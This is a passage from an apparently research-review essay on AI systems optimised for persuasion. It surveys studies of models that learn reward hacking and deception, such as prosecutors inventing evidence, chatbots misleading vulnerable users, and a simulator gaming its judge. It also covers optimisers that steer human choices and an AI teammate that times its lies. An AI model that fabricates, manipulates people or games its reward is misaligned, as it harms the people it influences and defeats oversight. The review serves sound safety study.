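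Standard tests for flattery and toxicity could not distinguish this chatbot from the original. Making safety examples up to 75% of the training data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, though it improved the test scores. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. That stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by bringing up the weather in New York.

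These conversations lasted only one or two turns, so a short horizon offers no protection when a lie is rewarded immediately, even though it restrained the recommender. In exploratory runs with up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not increase noticeably.

The simulation can't show how many people would reward a chatbot for encouraging their drug use, because the researchers decided that themselves. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough, which is a fair answer with respect to the 2% result. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models learned to mislead real human evaluators in lower-stakes settings.

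### Prosecutors that invent evidence

Approval is an indirect reward for influence. The fullest test of a direct reward is *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to play the prosecutor in criminal trials from London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, with a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as the juror. They instructed the prosecutor to be honest and to argue from each case's fixed list of evidence. The fixed list makes invented facts fairly easy to detect, which is rarely true in open debate.

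The prosecutor speaks three times, and after each speech the juror gives a probability that the defendant is guilty. A neutral juror starts at 50% and a stubborn one at 10%. The reward is the final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for using the right format. Wei and colleagues trained on 1,121 cases and tested on another 100.

Before training, the smaller model raised the stubborn juror's belief in guilt by 49 percentage points and the larger one by 37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points, to about 96%. Invented claims increased from about one per trial to more than six. The researchers tracked 42 persuasion strategies and classed 11 as misaligned, and the number of misaligned strategies in an average trial grew by more than a quarter. The largest increases were in false information, distortion of real evidence, and "belief coercion", which means telling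 the juror what to conclude. Dishonesty was more common with the stubborn juror. The smaller model gave false information in 73% of trials after training against the neutral juror, and in nearly all of them after training against the stubborn one.

In a case about a sailor's stolen clothes, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note and surveillance video from a pub. The video could not have existed, because the case comes from the Old Bailey records, which end in 1913.

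After training, both models also invented more claims in tasks they had not been trained on, when persuading a buyer to view a house or a patient to change their diet. The larger model's invented claims more than doubled.

Across 8,800 conversations, false information, distortion and belief coercion were among the strategies most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief, after the researchers allowed for differences between cases and prompts. Logical appeals were also positively associated with belief change. The reward did not distinguish honest argument from manipulation, so training could settle on whichever strategy was easiest to find.

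The juror's instructions made it especially easy for the prosecutor to invent evidence. They said that the prosecutor might withhold evidence but that any evidence it revealed was true. There was no defence lawyer, and the stubborn juror was also told to require decisive, corroborated proof. Because the list of evidence was fixed, the simplest way to supply more proof was to make it up. The experiment is strong evidence that rewarding belief change produces lies when the listener trusts whatever it hears, but weaker evidence about listeners who can check the claims.

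Wei and colleagues also tested whether the models knew they were lying. They collected invented claims from three stages of training and asked the models from each stage whether the claims were true. Claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false, but the later models were worse at recognising them. Models also made more mistakes when asked in the middle of a trial than when asked separately. Some of the fabrication was therefore confusion rather than deliberate deceit.

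### Guidance, penalties and lie detection

The first remedy was to tell the prosecutor which strategies it could not use. Before any training for persuasion, this cut misaligned strategies by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one. Fine-tuning on clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, cut them by 45% and 16%, respectively. Once training rewarded belief change again, the models soon went back to the forbidden strategies, sometimes after writing in their reasoning that these were forbidden.

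The researchers got a more lasting effect by subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy that appeared in a trial. After 200 steps, models that also had the written guidance used about 56% fewer such strategies. When the models had started from GPT-5.4-mini's examples, the reductions were 72% for the smaller model and 61% for the larger one. That combination gave the best balance of honesty and persuasion, comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

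Honesty came with smaller gains in persuasion. With guidance and the penalty but no examples, the change in the juror's belief grew by 27% for the smaller model and 26% for the larger one, compared with about 76% and 132% when belief change was the only goal.

The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced lying, perhaps partly because the formula could still give a higher reward for lying. Suppose an honest prosecutor moves the juror from 10% to 50% and earns 0.4. A prosecutor that invents a witness and reaches 90% earns 0.8 minus a penalty of 0.3, or 0.5. Inventing five more witnesses would not increase the penalty, because it applies only once per strategy in each trial. Penalizing every false claim would be an obvious improvement.

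The third remedy was to train the models to recognise fabrications. They became almost perfect at it but kept fabricating about as much as before, which suggests that being able to detect a lie does not give a model a reason to avoid telling one.

All these counts depend on one model, which played the juror, judged the strategies and set the penalties. A prosecutor could learn to satisfy this judge without becoming more honest. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of the judge's verdicts on 30 trials, including some by penalised models. This is reassuring, but the sample included no trials by the models trained on belief change alone, which produced the most striking figures.

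### A simulated listener as the source of reward

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, went further by using a model of the listener to reward each turn of the conversation. The persuader is Qwen3-4B. The listener is a frozen copy of Qwen3-14B with a psychological profile that the persuader can't see, such as that of a senior doctor who resents administrators and is hiding two past complications.

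After each reply, the researchers copy the conversation and put three yes-or-no questions to the listener in the copy. They ask whether the persuader understands its worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the listener feels more open to the proposal than before. For each question, they subtract the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes". The average of the three results is the listener's belief, B, which runs from −1 to 1, and the reward for turn t is

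(B_t − B_{t−1}) / 2.

In one conversation, a lab manager (the persuader) wants a senior scientist (the listener) to repeat an experiment before publishing. After two turns, the scientist's belief is −0.98. The manager then offers a 30-day plan with no forms or committees, the scientist's belief rises to 0.45, and the manager receives a reward of about 0.72 for that turn. The persuader is also rewarded for the listener's final decision, and a judge scores its overall strategy.

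Liu and colleagues trained versions with different parts of this reward and tested them on 120 new scenarios.

| Reward in training | Listener fully accepts | Listener still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.0% | 65.8% |
| Final decision | 24.2% | 49.2% |
| Final decision and judge's score | 35.8% | 39.2% |
| Change of belief only | 19.2% | 35.8% |
| All three | 52.5% | 17.5% |

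The best model without special training, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 25.8%. When the researchers doubled the weight on belief, full acceptance fell to at most 30%, because the persuader made listeners receptive without getting them to commit.

This setup applies the predictor and planner arrangement to training. The listener model receives no reward when someone changes their mind, and it doesn't learn from the conversations. It only estimates how a person with a given profile would answer, and the training process uses those estimates to reward influencing people. A predictor without goals could probably fill the same role if its operator let it answer these questions.

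A guardrail that checks one answer at a time would have difficulty stopping this kind of training. Each training step involves up to 1,152 yes-or-no questions about listeners, and the best version of the persuader took 60 steps, or up to about 69,000 questions, hardly any of which would look dangerous alone. The persuader works without the predictor once training ends, so cutting off access to the predictor then would have no effect.

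The persuader did not obviously learn to manipulate. It asked about the listener's concerns in about 80% of its opening turns and then offered concrete plans, much as a good negotiator would. But the experiment gave it little reason to be honest, since nothing in the reward depended on whether the 30-day plan existed. Liu and colleagues describe a possible fourth question, about whether the listener feels pressured, but didn't use it in any of these experiments.

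### Simulated listeners and real people

Comparing a model before and after training, or under two different rewards, is a good way to isolate the effect of the reward. But every experiment above used language models or simple formulas in place of a human audience, so the effect may not be the same with people.

The evidence mostly suggests that persuaders learn more than the quirks of the model they practise on. Liu and colleagues tested their persuader on a smaller set of 60 scenarios, and it won full acceptance from GPT-5.6 Luna in 75% of them and from Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45%, although it had trained with neither. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model trained against one Llama listener also became more persuasive with listeners from the Mistral and Qwen families.

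Language models could still share weaknesses that people lack. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found only slight agreement between models' judgments of whether an argument would change someone's mind and what people reported. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility, and less to novelty and emotion. An invented document is a sign of credibility, so simulated jurors may have rewarded fabrication more than real jurors would. A model trained with real jurors might lie less and exploit their emotions more.

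Rewards that favour dishonesty don't always increase it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) put models in customer service roles where the company gains by withholding what it owes customers. The researchers first confirmed that each model knew what the customer was entitled to. In small-scale training, rewards that favoured the company did not clearly increase lying, while training for honesty reduced it.

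The customers in that study were also simulated, but they could look up the company's policy. Among the models that lied often enough to measure, about 18% of lies to suspicious customers succeeded, compared with 58% of lies to trusting ones. The Old Bailey juror had been told to trust the evidence and had no way to check it. This may partly explain why training had such different effects in the two studies, although the methods and the amount of training also differed.

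None of the experiments with language models measured a lasting change in what anyone wanted. Wei and colleagues recorded a probability of guilt, and Liu and colleagues recorded agreement to a request. Their listeners existed only during the conversation, so nobody could ask them a month later whether they still agreed. The recommender studies follow tastes over time, but the researchers wrote the rules by which those tastes change.

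A more direct experiment would reward a model for influencing real people, then question those people again months later. Williams and colleagues considered training with real users too expensive and possibly unethical in the settings they studied, where the chatbot would have been trained through conversations with people who wanted help with an addiction.

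## Experiments that join a model of human choice to a separate optimiser

Researchers can test a system's influence on real people without training it on live participants. They fit a model to records of human choices, train a second program to steer the model, and recruit new participants only for the final test. Only the second program has the goal of influencing choices, because the model is trained only for accuracy. The campaign combines a predictor and a planner in the same way, but on a larger scale.

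Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan reported the most thorough experiments of this kind in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). They call the optimiser an "adversary", although they trained one to be fair. They used a model of human choice for training because training directly on people would have taken too long and required too many participants.

### Two squares and fifty rewards

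In the first task, a participant chooses between two squares on a screen 100 times. After each choice, a smiley face means they earned one cent and a sad face means they earned nothing. Before each choice, the adversary decides which squares will carry a reward, and it tries to make the participant pick one particular square, the target, as often as possible. It has to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, so it can't reward the target every time. Someone choosing at random would expect to earn the same from each square.

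The task and the budget come from Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, which announced a public competition to steer people under these rules. Dezfouli and colleagues used published records of 484 people doing the task and fitted a recurrent network to them. A recurrent network is a neural network with an internal state that summarises what has happened so far, and this one had only ten units, as Dezfouli and colleagues report in their supplement. Before each choice, it gives a probability for each square. Training minimised

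L = −Σ log π(a),

where π(a) is the probability the network gave to the choice the person actually made, and the sum runs over all people and trials. The formula rewards accurate predictions and is indifferent to which square people choose. The researchers then froze the network and trained the adversary against it by reinforcement learning, with a reward each time the simulated person picked the target.

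Dezfouli and colleagues then tested the adversary on 157 new people recruited online. The network took each participant's choices as input, and the adversary used the network's internal state to set the next rewards. On average, participants chose the target 70% of the time. The researchers compared this with the 50% expected from people with no preference, rather than with a control group.

The adversary had reached 76.4% against the simulated people, so it did only about six points worse against real ones. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of participants may have differed. They also recognise that an adversary can push the network into situations its training data never covered, where its predictions are poor, and they kept their networks small partly for that reason.

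In simulated sessions, the adversary starts by putting rewards on the target square several times in a row. Once the person keeps choosing the target, it assigns the other square's rewards to trials on which the person is unlikely to pick that square, so most of them go unseen. It then rewards the target only occasionally, and more often if the person starts choosing the other square. With some people, who try the other square, get nothing and go straight back to the target, the adversary puts a reward on the other square just after they have left it.

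An adversary is less effective against a kind of learner it wasn't trained on. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard model in which a learner keeps a running estimate of each option's value. It got Q-learners to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but the network fitted to people only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained for people reached 55.2% against Q-learners. Dan and Loewenstein had already found something similar in simulations. With a fixed schedule of rewards designed for Q-learners, they chose the target 64% of the time. A schedule designed for a different model of choice reached only 53%, less than the 55% from a crude rule that put the target's rewards first and the other square's last. A planner can tolerate prediction errors that don't change which option it ranks best, but a wrong model of how people learn can change that ranking.

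It is less clear how much the fitted model adds to what a good psychologist could do without one. The program that won the competition, described in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025), uses no fitted model. Its designers guessed that people are drawn to regularity, so the program rewards every second choice of the target, later every third, fourth and fifth, and breaks off the pattern whenever the participant tries the other square. Under the same reward budget, 262 participants chose the target 69.8% of the time.

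A hand-written rule based on a hunch did about as well as a trained network with a trained adversary, though the comparison is rough because the two studies had different participants. The choice task therefore shows that a planner can steer people using a predictor that has no goal, but it doesn't show that the planner needed the predictor. The fitted model's advantage is that it doesn't depend on someone having the right hunch, and the same procedure works on a different task with new data.

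The steering cost the participants very little money. Under the hand-written program, they earned about 25 cents in rewards, roughly what they would have earned by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly between the squares got 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for everyone else.

### Mistakes on demand, and a game of trust

Dezfouli and colleagues' second task tests whether people can hold back a habitual response. Over 350 trials, participants press the space bar when they see a common shape and do nothing when they see a rare one, which appears in 10% of trials. The adversary tries to cause as many errors as possible by rearranging the order of the shapes, without changing how often each appears. It gets no information about the participant.

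The researchers fitted the network to 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order. They then showed the shapes in the adversary's order to 139 new people, who made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 in the random order. The adversary had spread the rare shapes across the session but put more of them towards the end, when people are worse at holding back. The increase of about two errors is small, but the adversary could only change the order of two shapes, which limited its influence. The comparison is also weaker than a randomised trial because the random-order group had supplied the training data. The researchers excluded anyone with 32 or more errors from both groups.

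The third task is a game of trust with ten rounds. In each round, an investor receives 20 units, worth a cent each, and can send any number of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee can return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled sum. Participants played the investor and the adversary played the trustee.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained a network of three units to model how investors behave, using data from 232 people who had played against random repayments. They then trained two adversaries against that network, one to earn as much as possible for itself and the other to make the two players' total earnings equal.

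The greedy adversary usually made large repayments at first and then cut them sharply. If an investor sent very little in the early rounds, the adversary returned up to 75% to encourage a larger investment. In the last round, when repayments could no longer affect future investments, it returned nothing. Against 209 new people, it earned significantly more than the random trustee or the fair adversary.

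The fair adversary also had to win people's trust. If an investor sends 10 of their 20 units, the trustee receives 30 and can return a third of them, which leaves both players with 20. But if the investor sends fewer than 5, the trustee ends up with less than the investor even if it returns nothing. The fair adversary therefore made generous repayments early on, and later matched them more closely to what the investor had sent. In a test on 155 new people, it left a significantly smaller gap in earnings than either of the other trustees.

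The two adversaries differed only in U, in the terms of the planning rule. Both used the same forecasts of what makes investors generous, the greedy one to decide when to stop repaying and the fair one to get investments high enough to share equally.

Dezfouli and colleagues did not test whether participants noticed the manipulation. In the choice task, people never saw the rewards they had missed, so they had little sign of it. An investor who got nothing back in the final round could see that, but only after the money was gone.

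### One behaviour model for better and worse decisions

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) tested opposite goals in a more familiar setting, where an AI system makes a recommendation and a person decides. Each participant worked on one of four tasks: judging whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, or whether a text was toxic.

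Each recommendation came with an explanation, a set of scores for how much each fact or word had contributed to the recommendation. Two standard methods, LIME and SHAP, produce such scores. Li and Yin recorded the decisions of 272 people, who each judged 15 cases. For each task, they fitted a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation.

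The optimiser could change only the explanation. It started from random scores and adjusted them step by step to increase the predicted probability that the person would make a target decision. The scores had to add up in favour of the AI's actual recommendation but otherwise had no connection to the AI's reasons, because the optimiser never queried the AI.

For the harmful version, Li and Yin set the optimiser to steer participants towards decisions that discriminated between groups. The intended judgments were that every man had a high income and every woman a low one, or that every Black defendant would reoffend and no white defendant would. In the text tasks, they were that Democratic-leaning texts were biased and Republican-leaning ones unbiased, and that texts were toxic if they targeted white people but not if they targeted Black people. For the helpful version, the target was a best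 estimate of the right answer, which a separate method calculated from the AI's recommendation and people's unaided judgments.

New participants then saw one kind of explanation each. Harmful explanations went to 310 people, helpful ones to 276, and ordinary ones from LIME or SHAP to 603. The table compares the results with those for the ordinary explanations. A false positive is a wrong "yes", such as judging that someone will reoffend when they won't, and a false negative is a wrong "no".

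| Judgment | Accuracy of the behaviour model | Harmful explanations | Helpful explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 74% | More unequal false positives between men and women (p < 0.05) | Decisions more accurate |
| Reoffending | 79% | More unequal false positives between Black and white defendants (p < 0.05) | Decisions more accurate |
| Biased text | 65% | More unequal false negatives between political leanings (p < 0.01) | Decisions more accurate |
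| Toxic text | 76% | Weak evidence of more unequal false positives (p < 0.1) | No clear change |

Participants given ordinary explanations already judged toxic texts correctly more than 80% of the time, which left little room for improvement. The behaviour models were not especially accurate. The one for biased texts predicted only 65% of yes-or-no decisions correctly, but the optimiser still used it to shift people's decisions in both directions.

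Li and Yin had no group that saw random scores, so some of the harm might have come from losing a genuine explanation. That can't easily explain both results, because meaningless scores might make decisions worse but would be unlikely to make them more accurate in three tasks out of four.

Afterwards, participants rated the explanations for qualities such as transparency, usefulness and agreement with their own reasoning. Li and Yin found no significant differences between the ratings of altered and ordinary explanations, and conclude that people generally fail to detect the alteration. The ratings are only indirect evidence for that conclusion. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so could not compare the two, and asking about usefulness is a poor way to find out whether someone suspects that an explanation has been altered.

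The helpful explanations improved people's decisions by giving them reasons that a program had invented. In Akbulut and colleagues' terms, this is process harm without outcome harm, so judging influence only by its results would miss it. An employer could call the same system decision support and cite the accuracy figures as evidence.

Li and Yin advise protecting records of how people respond to AI recommendations, because anyone who has these records can fit a behaviour model without access to the AI that made the recommendations.

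### An AI teammate that chooses when to lie

An adviser that lies too often loses its influence, so a planner designed to mislead people over a longer period has to forecast their trust. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of making that forecast. Its 75 participants, all university students, played 25 rounds of a trivia game in teams of three, with an AI assistant as a fourth player.

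In each round, the students first answered alone. They then saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question, and each divided points among the four players according to whom they trusted. The team scored the points it had placed on players with the right answer. For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. After that, it aimed to lower the team's score and decided in each round whether to lie. When it lied, it backed the wrong answer of the player who had been most accurate so far.

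The first model of trust comes from cognitive psychology. It draws a person's trust in a teammate from the distribution

Beta(1 + w_s n_s, 1 + w_f n_f),

where n_s and n_f count the teammate's right and wrong answers, and w_s and w_f measure how strongly the person reacts to each. Suppose both weights are 1 and the assistant has been right 8 times out of 10. Average trust is then 9/12, or 75%, and one lie reduces it to 9/13, or 69%. The model then scales each person's trust in the four players so that it adds up to 1. Musaffar and colleagues estimated the weights from the ten honest rounds.

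The second model is a small neural network fitted to an initial set of games. It uses the players' accuracy over the previous five rounds and their answers in the current round to predict how the students will divide their points.

The thirteen teams that faced the assistant using the neural network had a significantly lower average score per round than in the honest rounds (p < 0.01). Scores also fell for the twelve teams that faced the assistant using the cognitive model, but not significantly (p = 0.12). The neural network's attack did significantly more damage than the cognitive model's (p < 0.05).

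Better prediction may not be the only reason the attack with the neural network worked better than the one with the cognitive model, because the two also differed in planning and reward. The attack with the cognitive model planned the whole game in advance, and its reward formula had an extra term for the balance of right and wrong answers. The attack with the neural network planned five rounds ahead and minimised only the team's score. A later version of *Learning to Lie* adds that the cognitive model predicts trust nearly as well as the neural network, which makes it less likely that prediction alone explains the difference in results.

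The experiment also had no group whose assistant gave wrong answers at random. Such an assistant would have lowered scores too, since the team would have lost a source of right answers. The students chose about the same mix of difficulty during the attack as before, so they did not face harder questions.

Of these experiments, this one gives the clearest sign that people noticed something. Teams facing the neural network's attack gave fewer and fewer points to the assistant's answers as the game went on. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this distrust came too late to prevent the damage. The game also told these students the right answer after every round, an advantage most people lack. The attack depends on that feedback too, which is one reason Musaffar and colleagues expect it to be largely ineffective in real settings.

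Those results come from people, but the researchers also replayed the recorded games to several language models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and asked them to divide the points. The models scored significantly worse in the attack rounds too, even though their instructions warned that a teammate might be malicious. They were judging a game that humans had played, and all of them are now old.

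### An audit for steering

The models of people in these experiments are hard to interpret, except for the cognitive model of trust. In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues replaced the human model with a recurrent network of only four units and used it to look for signs of steering. They studied a two-option choice task and a task with rare no-go signals, as Dezfouli and colleagues had.

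Researchers can calculate the fixed points of a network this small. A fixed point is the state the network would settle into if the same event kept happening, such as a person choosing one option and getting no reward. For that event, the fixed point was −0.24 without an adversary and +1.11 with one. If these figures are the log-odds of choosing the same option again, they correspond to probabilities of 44% and 75%. That would mean people facing an adversary stay with an option that has stopped rewarding them, as they might if it had only ever rewarded them occasionally.

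George and colleagues write in one abstract of the study that the adversary changes the "entire attractor landscape" of human decisions, and in another that it changes specific parts and leaves others intact. The second description fits their figures better, because the fixed points for rewarded choices did not clearly move in the choice task (p = 0.396).

The proposed audit fits one of these small networks to each user's activity log, calculates the fixed point for unrewarded choices, and flags users whose value falls outside the natural range. An auditor would need the logs but not the operator's code, which is an advantage. The natural range would be hard to find, because it requires data from people whom nobody has steered, and a service that steers all its users has no such data. A flag would also show only that someone's behaviour is unusual, and a supermarket app that changed its discounts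 for ordinary commercial reasons might trigger one.

George and colleagues also report that a person's fixed point at baseline predicts their susceptibility (r = −0.60), and that the 36% who resisted were close to indifferent between the options at baseline. They suggest using this to identify people at risk before any manipulation starts. The correlation may be partly an artefact, because if susceptibility means the change from baseline, anyone whose baseline the network underestimates will appear to have changed more. If final values were unrelated to baselines, the slope of susceptibility against baseline would be −1, and the reported slope is −0.86.

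If the prediction holds up, it would be just as useful to an operator choosing whom to target. One chatbot learned through training which 2% of its users to mislead, and a susceptibility score would identify such users in advance.

### What the planners were able to change

The experiments of Dezfouli and colleagues and of Li and Yin cleanly separated prediction from goal. Their human models learned from fixed records and received no signal from the steering, which is the main requirement of consequence-invariant training. The planners still steered people, so removing a predictor's goals does not remove the risk, at least in small tasks like these.

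Most of these planners used more than the predictor's answers. The adversary in the choice task read the network's internal state, and Li and Yin's optimiser worked backwards through the behaviour model to find which scores to change. But the adversary that rearranged the shapes trained only on simulated responses, so answers alone can be enough, at least for a small effect.

An optimiser may need a great many predictions from the human model to find an effective strategy. To choose the best adversary for the choice task, Dezfouli and colleagues tested each of 162 versions in 2,000 simulated sessions of 100 choices, which required more than 32 million predictions, not counting those used in training. A company that provided the human model and logged its users' queries would notice that many, but the log would not protect anyone if the company itself ran the optimiser. Each human model in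 these experiments also covered only one task. With a general model of human behaviour, whoever ran the optimiser would not have to collect data for each new task.

None of the experiments tried to change what people want. Participants in the choice task had no reason to care about either square except for the money, and they chose the target because the rewards they saw made it look better. In the competition's data, the target did pay more often per choice, because the program had hidden so many of the other square's rewards, so participants drew a sensible conclusion from selected evidence. The task changed their beliefs about which square paid more, and that change would probably disappear once they saw the full reward schedule. The sessions were also short, and none of the studies followed up with participants afterwards.

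Because the stakes were small, it is hard to tell whether the effects would be larger or smaller elsewhere. People may think harder when they have more than a few cents to lose, but a planner with months to work and a full history of someone's choices would also have far more information. The planner's control over the setting probably matters more than either. In the choice task, the planner decided every reward the participant could receive, and the hand-written program had a very large effect (a standardised size of 1.16). By contrast, Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges that found an average effect of only 0.04 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. A news app that picks everything the man reads is closer to the choice task, while a campaign that sends him one letter a week is closer to a nudge.

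## Benchmarks of human prediction and trials of AI persuasion

Each model of human behavior in those experiments covered one task. Researchers now have general models, and the best known is Centaur, published by Binz and colleagues in *Nature* in 2025. They trained a Llama language model on Psych-101, a collection of about 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. A user describes an experiment in ordinary words, adds what the participant has done so far, and gets a probability for each possible next choice. Peter Dayan, who co-wrote the Centaur paper, also worked on the adversary that steered people's choices between two squares.

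Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, acknowledge that Centaur often beats models that psychologists designed for a single task. They criticise Psych-101 for not following the same people from one experiment to the next. Centaur can therefore learn how people in general behave, but gets no practice using a person's behaviour in one situation to predict what that person will do in another.

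### Forecasting groups

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested Centaur and other language models on questions far from the psychology laboratory. They combined 20 datasets of moral dilemmas, gambles, personality questionnaires and opinion surveys, with participants from more than 130 countries. The model has to predict what share of a group gave each answer. Its score is

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)),

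where P is the group's real answers, Q is the prediction and U is an even split between the options. TVD, the total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to move to turn one set of percentages into the other. Suppose 70% of a group would divert a runaway train to save lives. An even split is wrong by 20 points, so a model that predicts 58% is wrong by 12 and scores 40. (In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, to avoid dividing by zero.)

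The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models did worse than predicting an even split. Centaur, a Llama model trained on millions of choices people made in laboratory experiments, scored 8.5. A version of the same Llama model with ordinary training in following instructions scored 16.6, so instruction training helped more than training on the laboratory choices.

Instruction training improved forecasts by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agree, but made them worse on questions where people are most divided. Centaur kept more of the original model's ability to represent disagreement. Campaigns care most about questions that divide people, so Centaur's low overall score may understate its value to a strategist.

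The models also forecast opinions better than choices, and did slightly worse with specific groups than with whole populations. The leading models scored one to five points lower for specific groups, on questions that Hu and colleagues had picked because groups answer them differently. All of these models are now old, and scores rose steadily with model size, which suggests that newer models would do better.

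Newer models still have trouble imitating large groups of people. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) built a model called Chiron and compared it with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 15 social science experiments that Chiron had not trained on. Each model simulated thousands of participants, one at a time. The researchers measured each experiment's effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of answers within them.

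Chiron's estimates were off by 0.22 on average, compared with 1.25 to 3.90 for the other three models. Those models' simulated participants answered too much alike, which made small differences between groups look very large. The three models also produced effects where the human experiments had found none. Chiron correctly showed no significant effect in 14 such cases, and none of the others did so in more than five.

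The comparison probably understates how well the other models would perform for a strategist. Instead of having a model play a thousand residents, the strategist could ask it what percentage would turn against the housing scheme. Hu and colleagues got much better forecasts from instruction-trained models by asking for percentages than by reading the probabilities the models gave to each answer.

An error of 0.22 is still large for persuasion, where real effects are often smaller. A campaign choosing between two similar letters could easily pick the wrong one. But a planner only needs to rank the options correctly. Chiron got the direction of 90.5% of effects right, and its estimates correlated with the human results at 0.87, although that figure comes from only 25 effects in eight studies.

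### Forecasting one person

To fill the gap in Centaur's data, Asano and colleagues recruited 601 people online and gave each person tasks from two of four categories: learning which options pay, weighing risk or delay, working out patterns, and dealing with other people. They then trained Cross-Centaur, a model with 8 billion parameters, to predict a person's choices in one task from a description of it and the person's record in another. When tested on people whose data was not used in training, Cross-Centaur had a better average than their own small version of Centaur in all four categories, although the small Centaur did slightly better on four of the twelve tasks.

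In the most informative test, the model received the right person's record, a stranger's record, or no record. The figures below are average penalties. Each penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person actually did, so lower is better.

| Task to predict | Own record | Stranger's record | No record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning which options pay | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.810 |
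| Weighing risk or delay | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.889 |
| Working out patterns | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.804 |
| Dealing with other people | 1.065 | 1.119 | 1.125 |

Using the person's own record instead of a stranger's always improved prediction, but not by much. The largest gap, 0.068, means that the predicted probability of the person's real choices rose by about 7%, for example from 50% to 53.5%. For working out patterns, the gain was under 1%. These figures show that a real individual signal can be weak, but they don't set a limit on what a platform could learn, because choices in small online games may reveal less about someone than years of browsing would.

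Chiron makes individual forecasts too, mostly by predicting some of a person's questionnaire answers from the others. Across 29 domains it was right 50.4% of the time, while the three frontier models were right 39.3% to 41.8% of the time. Its lead was smaller on four questionnaires it had not been trained to predict, where it scored 39.1% and the best competitor scored 37.0%. It also estimates personality and mood from a person's writing. These estimates correlated with people's own reports at 0.39 on average, which accounts for about 15% of the variation between people.

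In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model to talk like a person instead of an assistant. The model has only 8 billion parameters, but it averaged 64.6 on 23 tests of human simulation, close to GPT-5.5 (65.2) and Claude Opus 4.7 (65.5). In customer service conversations, which it was not trained on, its reactions resembled those of real customers almost as closely as real customers' reactions resembled one another.

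Part of its training used rewards from a language model that judged its conversations, and it learned to influence the judge. In one task, it began inserting remarks that the relationship between the speakers deserved a perfect score. The researchers detected such cheating in 20% to 25% of its outputs before they added a penalty that nearly eliminated it. Chiron's developers trained it on fixed data, with no reward for anyone's reaction to its answers. In that respect it is much closer to a goal-free predictor, although it started from a language model that already had tendencies of its own.

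Some developers discuss manipulation directly. Ye and colleagues warn that inferring people's dispositions "could enable targeted persuasion or manipulation", and call for human oversight and safeguards. Zhou and colleagues list possible misuses, including manipulative dialogue at scale and the use of simulated people to make products more engaging at users' expense. Hu and colleagues mention dual use only in general terms, while Asano and colleagues caution against treating simulations as definitive answers about individuals or society.

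Ye et al. and Zhou et al. have nevertheless put their models online for anyone to download. They ask people to use the models only for research, but a campaign running its own copy would face no outside guardrails and leave no log with the developer.

### Accurate forecasts that are useless for steering

None of these benchmarks measures how well a model can influence a person. Suppose a model predicts that the man with the news app will vote against the housing scheme whichever letter he gets, and he does. The prediction is correct, but it gives the campaign no way to influence him. The strategist needs to know how much each letter would change his chance of voting against the scheme.

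Chiron's individual tests require a model to predict a person's answers, and its simulated experiments require it to predict how much a treatment changes a group's average. Neither tests whether it can predict how much a message would change one particular person. Researchers can't observe that effect directly, because they can't see how the same person would respond both with and without the message. They have to estimate it from other people, and the accuracy of the estimate is limited by how closely those people resemble the person in question.

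A low score on a prediction benchmark doesn't make a model harmless. Li and Yin's model of how people judge biased texts was often wrong, but their optimiser could still use it, because the model had learned how people's decisions varied with the explanations they saw, which is the information a planner needs.

### Whether knowing the person helps

Persuasion trials test more directly whether detailed knowledge of individuals is the main source of influence. If it were, messages written for a particular person should persuade much better than good messages written for everyone.

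The best-known results on personalisation seem to conflict. Matz and colleagues reported in 2024 that AI-written messages were significantly more persuasive when the AI tailored them to the reader's psychological profile. Hackenburg and colleagues, in large experiments that *Science* published in 2025, found that personalisation had only small effects and that the number of facts the model supplied mattered more. Akbulut and colleagues compare the two studies and suggest that the results conflict partly because the studies defined and carried out personalisation differently.

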